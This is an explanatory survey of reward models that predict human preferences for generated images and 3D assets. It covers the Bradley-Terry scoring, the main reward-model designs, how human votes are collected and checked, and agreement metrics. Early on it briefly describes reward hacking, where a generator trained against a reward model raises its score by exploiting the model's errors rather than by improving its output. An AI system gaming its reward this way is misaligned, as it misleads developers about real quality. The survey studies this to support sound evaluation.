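# Reward models as substitutes for human raters of generated images and 3D assets

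## How a reward model learns which image people prefer

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. The same prompt gives a different picture on every run, and people prefer some of these pictures to others. The surest way to find out which ones is to have people vote, but votes cost money and take time, and a developer comparing twenty versions of a generator needs thousands of them.

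A reward model substitutes for human raters. Developers train it on votes people have already cast, and it then gives a new image a score that should predict how much people will like it as a response to its prompt. Some reward models take two images and predict which one people would pick. Developers now score 3D assets (digital objects with a shape and a surface appearance) the same way, though most methods began with images. Older metrics were cruder. Fréchet Inception Distance, long the standard one, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of a set of photographs and ignores the prompts.

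### What developers do with the scores

Ranking generators is the least demanding use of a reward model. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored 1,000 images from each of six generators and compared the averages. A reward model can score many individual images wrongly and still rank the generators correctly, because the errors mostly cancel in the average unless they are biased towards one generator's style.

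Filtering is harder. The developer generates several candidates for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. The reward model has to rank individual images from the same generator, which may differ very little, and its errors don't average out. Picking the maximum also favours overestimates, since the top image out of a hundred is likely to have a score that is too high. Filtering can still work. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) generated a hundred images for each of a hundred prompts and kept the image that their reward model, PickScore, scored highest for each prompt. People preferred it to an ordinary image from the same generator in 71.4% of comparisons.

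Training asks the most, because the score becomes the thing to maximise. In reinforcement learning the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

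where $r(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and the second term charges the generator $p_\theta$ for drifting away from its original version $p_{\text{ref}}$, at a price set by $\beta$. Xu and colleagues proposed a more direct route, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). A reward model is a differentiable network, so the algorithm can compute which small change to an image would raise its score and pass that information straight back into the generator's parameters.

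A filter can only choose among images that the generator already makes, whereas training moves the generator towards whatever raises the score, including kinds of image that no rater voted on. Reward hacking is a gain in reward-model score that comes from exploiting the reward model's errors rather than from better output. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal worsens performance on that goal.

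### The Bradley-Terry model

Votes are choices between two images, and a score is a number attached to one. The Bradley-Terry model links them. Suppose that every image has a positive strength $s$, and that its chance of winning a vote is its share of the combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so write the strength as $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the network's score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

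$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the first image scores 1.2 and the second 0.7, the gap is 0.5, $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607, and the first image has a 1/1.607 or 62% chance of winning.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.7 give the same 62% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring image as any other pair 0.5 apart. Raters compare images made from one prompt, so their votes don't show how a score on "a red bicycle" relates to a score on "a city at night". Adding ten points to the score of every bicycle image would fit the votes equally well. Anyone who compares two generators by their average scores should therefore run both on the same prompts.

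Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiply the probabilities of all the votes, take the logarithm, change the sign, and what remains to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big]$$

averaged over all pairs, where $r_w$ is the score of the image that won the vote and $r_l$ that of the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the first image did win and 0.97 if the second one won. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard each vote pushes the two scores apart, equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. That comes to 0.38 for the expected result and 0.62 for the upset. A vote that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes it.

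Elo scores, which come from chess, apply the same formula to generators instead of images. Generator A's expected win rate against generator B is $1/(1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400})$, so a generator rated 87 points higher should win the same 62% of the time. The votes usually come from public sites. On the Pick-a-Pic web app, a visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie; the app then replaces the rejected image with a new one. Arena, another public voting site, asks visitors for the same kind of choice, and researchers have since trained a reward model on its votes. The classic Elo procedure updates both ratings after every vote and changes them more when the result is unexpected, so the final ratings depend slightly on the order of the votes. Kirstain and colleagues therefore shuffled their 14,000 votes fifty times when they rated 45 generator settings.

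### Where the formula breaks

If each image gets one score, the predicted preferences must form a single ranking, but raters' preferences don't always do so. For example, a prompt might ask for ten lanterns, and image A has ten but looks dull, B has nine and looks better, and C has eight and looks best. Raters who overlook a difference of one lantern but notice a difference of two will prefer B to A and C to B for their looks, but A to C for its lantern count. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If raters favor the winner by the same margin in each pair, the loss is lowest when all three images get the same score, so the reward model gives each image a 50% chance of winning every comparison.

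A reward model's single score combines qualities that a developer may want to measure separately. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in a typical pair differ in style, visible flaws and faithfulness to the prompt all at once. A reward model can therefore predict most votes from appearance without learning to check whether the image matches the prompt.

Because the formula gives each image a fixed score, it also can't account for how the other image in a pair affects people's judgment. For example, a sixth finger in a portrait is obvious next to a portrait with a normal hand, but people are unlikely to notice it next to one whose subject has both hands in his pockets. The six-fingered portrait may lose badly to the first and compete evenly with the second, even if people would call those two equally good.

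A reward model trained on pooled votes averages people's tastes. Suppose six raters in ten always prefer a painterly version of a scene and four always prefer a photographic one. The model scores the painterly image 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of it being preferred, even though each rater always makes the same choice. A filter built on this score gives everyone the painterly image. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, see the averaging as a strength, since a model that has learned from many raters can match the votes more often than one rater matches another. This is a good argument for using pooled scores to rank generators for the general public, but a weaker one for using them to please a particular user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits personalised rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs, holding back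 50 choices per user for testing.

### The designs of 2022 and 2023

Most early designs start from CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to map a picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared vector space.

The simplest of these reward models is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP's image vector. In its plainest form, the network is one linear layer that multiplies each of the vector's several hundred entries by a learned weight and adds up the results. It rates the image's aesthetics without taking the prompt as input, so a good-looking picture of a cat gets the same rating whether the user asked for a cat or a tractor. Its training used ratings that people had given to photographs in the AVA dataset and to generated images in the Simulacra dataset, without pairwise votes or the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers of Stable Diffusion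 used the predictor to help clean their generator's training data.

PickScore and HPSv2 bring in the prompt by fine-tuning both of CLIP's encoders. Each takes a prompt and an image, encodes them separately, and outputs the inner product of the two vectors times a constant:

$$r(x, c) = E_{\text{txt}}(c) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot T$$

Before fine-tuning, this score measures how well an image matches a caption. Fine-tuning on votes shifts it towards what people prefer. Both papers describe their loss as a divergence between the recorded choice and a softmax over the two scores. When the rater picks one of two images, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. PickScore's training also counts a tie as half a win for each image, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

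PickScore and HPSv2 differ mainly in whose votes they learned from. PickScore's training set held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users of the Pick-a-Pic app, who judged images for prompts they had written themselves. A few prompts appeared many times, so Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurred. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors. HPSv2 learned from hired raters. Its full dataset contains 798,090 choices on images from four generators and on real photographs, and 645,090 of those choices were for training.

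ImageReward appeared slightly earlier, in April 2023, and treats the prompt differently. A CLIP-based scorer encodes the image and the prompt separately and combines them only in a final inner product. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model, and uses cross-attention to add information from the image to the text features before a small network computes the score. To create the training data, annotators from a professional labelling company ranked four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties contains 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts were enough to produce 136,892 comparisons. The model overfitted quickly on so few prompts, and Xu and colleagues had to freeze part of the network to prevent this.

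Researchers still use these older designs. Su and colleagues listed ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 among the widely used reward models of 2026 and tested all three as baselines. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the training reward, and Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on a score from the HPSv2 line. Hong and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor only to monitor training on other rewards.

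### Vision-language models as reward models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs have learned from far more material than the captions used to train CLIP, and since 2025 developers have built most new reward models on them.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) makes the smallest change to the recipe. It feeds the image and the prompt to a VLM and passes the VLM's internal features through a small network, which outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, where older models gave one number. Ma, Shui and colleagues name Qwen2-VL as the VLM, but Su and colleagues and Kao and colleagues both list HPSv3 under the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The predicted chance that one image beats another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both images' score distributions. A wide spread pulls this prediction towards 50%, so the model can represent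 uncertainty about a pair without shrinking the gap between the means.

The HPSv3 training set held 1.17 million pairs and mixed images from 16 generators with real photographs. Somewhat oddly, Ma and colleagues trained on the annotators' pairs only where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. This removed most of the doubtful votes that the spread should absorb, except perhaps among the choices Midjourney users made on Discord, which they did not filter. In 2026, HPSv3 is used both as a baseline and as a training reward.

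A VLM can also write its judgment as text, without an added scoring network. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, which is trained to do this. It writes a rating when given a caption and one image, or writes which image is better when given a caption and two. Training uses the standard text-prediction loss, computed only on the answer. Of the roughly 236,000 training samples, about 36,000 pairs and 32,700 rated images concern image generation; the rest come from video and from questions about images and videos. Kao and colleagues still use UnifiedReward as a baseline. A successor, UnifiedReward-Think, writes out its reasoning before its judgment. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a model trained to do this also judges better when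 it skips the written reasoning.

Written ratings come in steps, so two images can easily receive the same one. A reward model can score more finely by using the probability of a certain answer. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show a VLM two images, the prompt and a list of criteria, and ask whether one image is better than the other. The score is the probability that the next word is "yes". They trained versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters on comparisons with reasons written by a stronger VLM.

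RewardDance also departs from the Bradley-Terry model, since an image's score depends on the image beside it. This could in principle capture the six-fingered portrait, but it requires choosing a reference image. When training a generator, the ByteDance team samples several images per prompt, compares them using the reward model, and uses the winner as the reference. For filtering, they use a faster variant that scores each image alone.

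### Learned criteria in plain language

Judging outputs doesn't strictly require a model trained on votes. A VLM judge is a general VLM prompted to rate or compare outputs, often with a list of written criteria. The list is the weak point, because whoever writes it is guessing what people care about and how much.

AutoRubric-T2I learns the list from votes and leaves the VLM itself unchanged. Kao and colleagues start with 256 pairs from an existing vote dataset. They show a VLM each pair together with the human choice, ask it to explain the choice, and have it turn the explanation into criteria that would apply to other images as well. A VLM judge then checks every image against every criterion $j$, and the probability that it answers "yes" becomes the image's score $s_j$ on that criterion, between 0 and 1. The total is a weighted sum, which goes into the familiar formula:

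$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big(s_j(A) - s_j(B)\big)\Big)$$

Say the criteria are the right number of objects (weight 2), undistorted bodies (weight 1) and good lighting (weight 0.5). Image A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on them, and image B scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The weighted differences are 1.2, −0.2 and −0.2, they add up to 0.8, and A has a 69% chance of winning. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the method's own.)

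Kao and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression on the votes, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights' total size that pushes the weights of redundant or uninformative criteria to exactly zero. They keep only positive weights, because with a negative one an image could lose points for satisfying a criterion. They then collect the pairs that the current list ranks incorrectly, prompt the VLM for missing criteria, add these to the list and fit the weights again. Early rounds focus on pairs where the wrong image scored much higher. Later rounds focus on pairs where both images scored high but in the wrong order, which need finer criteria to separate. Kao and colleagues drop a pair as probable noise after it has come up more than four times.

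Kao and colleagues say they used votes for less than 0.01% of the annotated data, but 256 pairs are about 0.02% of HPSv3's 1.17 million. They also picked the 256 with the help of an existing reward model, which estimated how clear-cut each pair was, so the saving depends partly on the data used to train that model. The developer gains a score that can be read line by line, but each image still gets one fixed total, so the lantern circle, the six-fingered portrait and the divided audience are as much of a problem as before.

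AutoRubric-T2I's criteria also seem to make a better training signal than HPSv3 itself. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3, and its score on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, an automatic test of how well images follow prompts, fell from 61.0 to 58.8. Training against criteria learned from HPSv3's votes instead raised the score from 61.0 to 62.7. They then asked 30 people to pick the best of four images for each of 20 prompts: one from the untrained generator, one from a generator trained on an ordinary reward model, one from a generator trained on an earlier method's criteria, and one from a generator trained on AutoRubric-T2I's. People chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about as wide as it would be for 600 independent votes. Because the votes covered only 20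 prompts, the real uncertainty is larger, though probably not large enough to account for the lead.

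## Collecting the human votes to test against

To test whether a reward model can replace human raters, a developer needs votes that were not used to train it. People choose between two outputs, and their choice becomes the reference label for that pair. The developer then counts how often the reward model makes the same choice. The label depends on the two outputs and on who voted, what they saw and which answers they could give.

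Two collections of votes on 3D assets differ on nearly all of these points. For *3DGen-Bench* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues paid 47 annotators to judge assets from 19 generators under detailed guidelines. Ebert's *3D Arena* (2025) describes a public site where anyone with an account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can vote with hardly any instructions. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes between June 2024 and the end of May 2025.

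### Who votes

Public votes cost little and come from people who choose to take part, but the developer has little control over what they vote on. Prompts that appear more than 50 times make up 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic but only 4.7% of its distinct prompts, according to Wu and colleagues, so a test drawn at random from those votes would draw heavily on a few prompts. Visitors to a public site run by Zhang and colleagues cast 6,351 votes on assets made from text but only 1,694 on assets made from images, even though more of the generators worked from images.

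A developer who pays raters can choose the pairs they compare, and can train, test and dismiss them. Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of images, hired 61% of the applicants, and had seven checkers re-examine at least a tenth of the work. To allow for differences in taste, they could hire an applicant who disagreed with the checkers but explained their choices well. Zhang and colleagues paid $6 an hour, about $4,700 in all, which comes to roughly 780 hours of work.

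Both teams describe their raters as experts, but not necessarily in art. Wu and colleagues say that theirs were average annotators without special training in art. Their expertise was in the labelling rules. Training raters in such rules probably raises agreement partly by replacing people's own trade-offs with the researchers'. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave their annotators written advice on what to do when the criteria for a good image conflict. A game studio that needs meshes it can animate would want votes from people who animate meshes, for whom trained annotators and passing visitors are poor substitutes.

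### What the raters see

A single view can't show all of a 3D asset, so Zhang and colleagues showed their annotators rotating videos. Annotators compared two assets made from the same prompt by different generators, each shown in three videos: a normal map, the bare shape without texture, and the fully textured asset. If a generator paints wrinkles onto a smooth face, they may look like real relief in the textured video but disappear in the other two. All annotators saw the same views, so two of them couldn't disagree merely because one had missed the back, but they also couldn't zoom in on a suspicious seam.

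Ebert's voters can turn and enlarge both assets freely, switch to a wireframe view of the underlying structure, and see the polygon count. But they don't have to do any of this, and a vote after one glance at the front counts as much as a vote after a full inspection. The site also displays meshes with simulated lighting but Gaussian splats (assets built from many small coloured blobs instead of triangles) without it, which makes the splats look brighter. Votes between a mesh and a splat therefore partly reflect how the site displays them.

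Raters also see the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that users often write contradictory prompts, such as requests for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as clear sentences with fewer style words. This makes rating easier, but the test prompts are then tidier than the ones users type.

### Comparing, scoring and calling a tie

Raters can score each output on its own instead of comparing two. Scores can show that both outputs are terrible, which a plain choice between them can't, but people differ in how strict they are. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people scored each image on a five-point scale. All three gave the same score for about 25% of the samples, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. Even a one-point difference can reverse the order of two images. If a strict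 rater gives the better image a 3 and a lenient rater gives the worse one a 4, the worse image ranks higher. Having one person compare both images avoids this problem because the same strictness applies to both.

Zhang and colleagues collected scores as well as votes. To keep the scores consistent, they had annotators view all the assets for a prompt together and rank them before scoring any. Two annotators scored each asset, and the team tolerated differences of one point between them. This seems reasonable on the scale from 0 to 9, but they also used a scale from 0 to 1, where the same tolerance would allow any disagreement.

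For the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues had ten annotators rank each of 400 groups of nine or ten images, which gave 153,000 pairwise comparisons. But the comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, and a ranking can't contain a circular preference like the one among the three lantern pictures, even if the rater would have voted that way when comparing two images at a time.

If there is no tie option, a rater who sees no difference between two outputs has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a preference. A tie option lets the rater answer honestly, but it also lets a lazy rater choose "tie" without comparing the outputs. 3DGen-Bench gave annotators four options: the first asset is better, the second is better, tie, and both bad. The last two options help a developer who filters outputs tell equally good pairs from equally bad ones, but the comparison labels used for the team's own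 evaluators merge these two answers into one value.

### One verdict or five

Ebert deliberately gives voters no criteria, so that they reveal what they care about unprompted. These votes suit a developer who wants to know what will appeal to the public. They don't show why an asset won. Ebert concludes that looks counted for more than the clean mesh structure that professionals need. He proposes a separate vote, with its own Elo score, in which people see only the wireframe and the polygon count.

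Zhang and colleagues split the verdict from the start. For every pair, their annotators voted on five criteria:

- **Geometry plausibility:** the shape makes physical sense, without a second face on the back of the head or fragments floating nearby.
- **Geometry details:** the surface has fine, intentional features, as opposed to noise.
- **Texture quality:** colours and materials look right and stay consistent from every side.
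- **Geometry-texture coherence:** the texture follows the shape and doesn't hide or fake details in it.
- **Prompt-asset alignment:** the asset shows what the prompt asked for, in the right number and arrangement.

An asset can win on texture and lose on shape, and a developer can test a reward model on each separately. Votes on images usually lack this detail. *EditReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for edited images, lists the ImageReward and HPSv3 datasets as having a single criterion and offers about 200,000 human-labelled examples with several. (The ImageReward annotators did rate each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, but the comparisons come from the overall ranking they made afterwards.)

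### Checking the votes

Zhang and colleagues drew 13,680 pairs at random and divided them into 456 packs of 30. They collected 114,576 raw votes and kept 68,400, which is exactly five votes for each pair, one per criterion. Most of the 40% they dropped were extra votes rather than bad ones, since 240 of the packs went to two annotators, which produced 36,000 extra votes. The paper doesn't explain the other 10,000 or so.

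The researchers checked the votes in three ways. First, they labelled 287 of the pairs themselves and counted how often each annotator picked the opposite side. This catches people who misunderstood the task, but also people whose taste differs from the researchers'. Second, they counted the same kind of conflict between the two annotators who separately labelled each doubled pack. This doesn't depend on the researchers' taste, but it doesn't show which of the two annotators was careless. Both checks miss an annotator who always clicks "tie", because a conflict requires one vote for the left asset and one for the right. Third, they therefore looked at each annotator's share of "tie" and "both bad" votes. Since the pairs were random, an annotator with far more of these than everyone else was probably not looking carefully.

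Zhang and colleagues don't publish the conflict or tie rates. The doubled packs cover more than half of the pairs and would have been ideal for measuring how often two people agree about a 3D asset. The final dataset has only one label per pair and criterion, so readers can't calculate the agreement rate from it.

3D Arena relies on logins and a statistical test for quality control. Ebert compares each user's votes with the consensus of the other voters and flags an account if a disagreement that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The test flagged 31 of 8,096 users. Ebert reports that 99.75% of users are authentic, but these counts give 99.6%.

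Neither number is good evidence of how carefully people voted, because most users cast too few votes for the test to work. Suppose an honest user sides with the consensus 70% of the time (the paper doesn't give the rate). The probability that this user opposes it in eight votes out of eight is $0.3^8$, or about 0.00007, which is not rare enough to flag. Half of the users cast eight votes or fewer, so under this assumption the test can't flag them however they vote. Somebody who clicks at random would still agree with the consensus half the time, and the test would need about a hundred votes to detect this. Only 3.7% of users cast more than fifty. The accounts it can catch belong to persistent saboteurs and, unfortunately, to people with firm and unusual taste, such as a 3D artist who always votes for the cleaner mesh.

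### The human ceiling

If people disagree about a pair, no evaluator can agree with all of them. The human ceiling is the highest agreement an evaluator can be expected to reach, given how often people disagree. The ceiling also depends on how the developer turns votes into labels.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer image A to image B. An evaluator does best by picking A. If the label is one random person's vote, that choice will match it 80% of the time. If the label is the majority vote of five people, the choice will match it 94% of the time, because five people rarely produce a majority for B. Two random people agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On a test made up of such pairs, an accuracy of 75% would be close to the maximum for single votes but well below the maximum for majority votes. An evaluator that scored 75% against single votes would also agree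 with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgment were no better than theirs.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two of their hired annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. A researcher agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time but with the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time. The increase is in the direction the example predicts, but the reported spreads of 8.5 and 6.2 points are about as large as the increase. The same table reports that a single annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, well below the rate at which annotators matched each other. This makes no obvious sense, and Xu and colleagues don't explain it.

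The ceiling also depends on which generators are in the test. In the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. Agreement was 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, two generators of similar quality, and 65.2% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. A developer can therefore make any decent reward model look better by adding a few bad generators to the test. In a test of two versions of the same generator, people will probably agree at a rate near the bottom of this range.

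Agreement between annotators also depends on the prompts. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators graded how strongly they preferred one set of images over another. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.57 and 0.58 for two collections of photo descriptions but 0.33 for a third, apparently harder collection of prompts. Counting only which set they preferred, and not how strongly, raised the last figure to 0.41.

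Much higher agreement figures usually come from a different kind of question. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the VLM judge for their benchmark UniGenBench, against five annotators. Each annotator looked at 400 combinations of a prompt, an image and one requirement, 40 for each of ten categories, and answered whether the image met the requirement. Reported agreement between annotators was 92% overall, ranging from 96% for style to 85% for logical reasoning. However, the average across the ten equally large categories is 90%, and the paper doesn't describe how agreement was computed. Gemini matched the annotators' majority 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66.

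Wang and colleagues call the agreement between annotators a "practical human reference ceiling". If they mean agreement between two people, the ceiling against a majority of five is higher, and the nine-point gap understates how far Gemini falls short. More importantly, these figures don't apply to preferences, since people can agree that a picture contains ten lanterns and still disagree about whether it is good. The same paper takes 10% as a typical rate of human disagreement about image preferences, whereas Xu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on more than a third of the pairs.

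### Carelessness, taste and easy tests

Two raters may disagree because one wasn't paying attention, because the outputs are nearly equal, or because they like different things. A developer should remove careless votes, but removing votes that reflect different tastes makes the audience look more united than it is.

The HPSv2 figures allow a rough estimate of how much carelessness lowers agreement. Random clicking lowers it even on the easiest comparisons. Since Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, at most about 7% of their votes can have been random, assuming they were equally careful on every pair. That much random clicking would lower agreement on FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP by only about two points, from 63.5% to the observed 61.6%. Nearly all of the disagreement there must come from close calls and differences in taste. *Offline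 Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* also supports this, because both sets of images fitted the prompt in the cases its authors examined where all three annotators disagreed.

Raters may disagree about a pair because the two outputs are nearly equal or because their tastes differ. To tell which, a developer can show the same person the same pair again some weeks later. People with a real preference will mostly repeat their choice, while people who were indifferent will often reverse it. 3DGen-Bench compares annotators with the researchers and with each other, but not with their own earlier votes.

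Majority labels remove both careless votes and minority tastes. A 3–2 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so the test no longer shows which pairs divided people. In the example above, an evaluator that always picks image A scores 94% against majorities of five, even though one user in five prefers B. Choosing the raters can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues took their 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, which probably removed some careless work but also moved the test towards the researchers' taste.

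Discarding ties makes a test look easier in another way, because it removes the pairs that are hardest to call. Suppose people have a clear favourite in 70 of 100 pairs and declare a tie in the other 30. An evaluator that picks the favourite in 56 of the 70 has an accuracy of 80%. If the raters had been forced to choose in the other 30, their choices would have been close to coin flips, so the evaluator would have matched about 15 of them and its accuracy would have been 71%. Leaving out ties is fair if only clear differences matter, which may be the case when ranking very different generators, but much of filtering involves judging close pairs. Discarding ties also raises the agreement between people, so the developer has to measure the human ceiling on the same pairs. Otherwise, an ordinary evaluator will appear to beat it.

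## Computing agreement, and correcting scores with a small human sample

There are several ways to measure how well an automatic evaluator agrees with people's votes, and each measures a different aspect of agreement. In 3DGen-Bench, HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) scores far below PickScore on one measure and above it on another.

### Agreement on single pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the human-preferred output higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The metric suits a developer who filters outputs, because it estimates how often the evaluator would keep the image that people would keep. It depends only on the order of the two scores, so it can compare an evaluator that scores from 0 to 1 with one that scores from −10 to 10.

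Dropping ties makes the test easier. The developer can instead count each tie as half a match or have the evaluator predict ties. Reward models almost never give two images the same score, so predicting ties requires the developer to choose a score gap below which a pair counts as a tie, using votes outside the test. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs ties, and the evaluator picks people's favourite in 60 of the other 80. If the chosen gap correctly marks 8 of the ties but also turns 10 correct verdicts into ties, the evaluator agrees with people on 58 of the 100 pairs.

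That last figure is an exact match rate, the share of items on which the evaluator gives the same label as the human rater. It works for ratings as well as votes, but it counts all misses equally. If the rater gives a 5 on a five-point scale, a 4 from the evaluator lowers the rate as much as a 1. The match rate expected from random guessing also falls as options are added, from 50% with two to 33% with three and 20% with five, so exact match rates aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options.

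Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. In *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), two VLM judges compared 3D meshes made from the same photograph and agreed on 83% of 120 pairs, for a kappa of 0.66. When each option wins about half the time, $p_e$ is close to 0.5 and kappa is about twice the agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

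Kappa is more useful than accuracy when one answer is much more common. If 90% of images meet a requirement, an evaluator that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. When Wang and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, its accuracy on style was 90% and its kappa was 0.76, which implies that about 58% agreement would have come by chance. If the answers had been evenly split, kappa would have been 0.80.

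Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for mistakes the judges share. Asaria and colleagues used two VLMs as judges, and if both overlook the same kind of hole in a mesh, their agreement goes up. The researchers skipped an optional human check, so their kappa of 0.66 measures only how consistent the two judges are with each other.

### Agreement on scores and rankings

When raters give scores instead of votes, developers often report Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the evaluator's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. Pooling different prompts can make this number misleading. Suppose people rate two pictures of a bicycle 4 and 5, while the evaluator gives them 5 and 4. People rate two pictures of a city 1 and 2, and the evaluator gives them 2 and 1. The correlation over all four pictures is 0.8, even though the evaluator scored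 the worse picture higher for both prompts. The correlation is high because both people and the evaluator scored the bicycles above the cities. Computing the correlation within each prompt and then averaging removes this effect, and gives −1 in this example.

For ranking generators, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. List every pair of generators, count the pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as people ($C$) and the pairs it reverses ($D$), and compute

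$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The share of generator pairs in the right order is then $(1+\tau)/2$. 3DGen-Score, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own votes, reached a tau of 0.711 on nine text-to-3D generators, averaged over five criteria. Nine generators form 36 pairs, so it ordered about 31 of them (86%) correctly on average, ranging from 27 for prompt alignment to 35 for the fit between texture and shape. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine changes tau by 0.056, so a small lead in tau may come from a single swap.

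An evaluator that is often wrong on single pairs can still rank two generators correctly almost every time. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 70% of prompts, and the evaluator agrees with them 65% of the time, with errors that don't favour either generator. It will pick A on 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 56% of prompts. Over 400 prompts, A has about a 99% chance of coming out ahead, although the evaluator badly understates A's lead.

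The same evaluator is of little help when two generators are nearly equal. If people prefer A on only 52% of prompts, it picks A on 50.6%, and over 400 prompts it ranks A first about 60% of the time. A high tau therefore depends partly on how far apart the generators are. In 3DGen-Bench's human ranking of the nine text-to-3D generators, the best and worst differ by 396 Elo points, which implies a 91% win rate, while third and fourth place differ by 23 points, which implies 53%. A developer choosing between two versions of one generator usually faces a small gap like the one between third and fourth place.

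### Allowing for mistakes by raters

Human votes contain mistakes too, and these lower the measured accuracy of even a good evaluator. Suppose that each pair has an underlying preference, the choice most people would make after a careful look. The evaluator matches it with probability $e$, and a single rater matches it with probability $r$. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

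$$\text{observed agreement} = e\,r + (1-e)(1-r)$$

If an evaluator matches the underlying preference 80% of the time and raters match it $r$ = 85% of the time, the evaluator agrees with the raters 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time. A developer who knows $r$ can recover the evaluator's accuracy by subtracting $1-r$ from the observed agreement and dividing by $2r-1$. Here that gives (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80.

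A developer can't observe $r$ directly but can solve for it by having two people vote on the same pairs. Two raters agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which is 74.5% when $r$ is 0.85. The 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's annotators would imply an $r$ of about 78%, which would also be the human ceiling for single votes. The 80% evaluator's observed agreement rises from 71% against a single rater who is right 85% of the time to 76% against the majority of three such raters.

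The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because pairs that are hard for people tend to be hard for evaluators too. Suppose everyone gets half the pairs right because they are obvious, while on the other half the evaluator is right 60% of the time and raters 70%. Their average accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but observed agreement is now 77%, from which the formula estimates the evaluator's accuracy as 89% instead of 80%. Corrected accuracies are therefore likely to be too high. The correction also counts every minority vote as a mistake, even where tastes differ.

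### How a softmax can hide a good ranking

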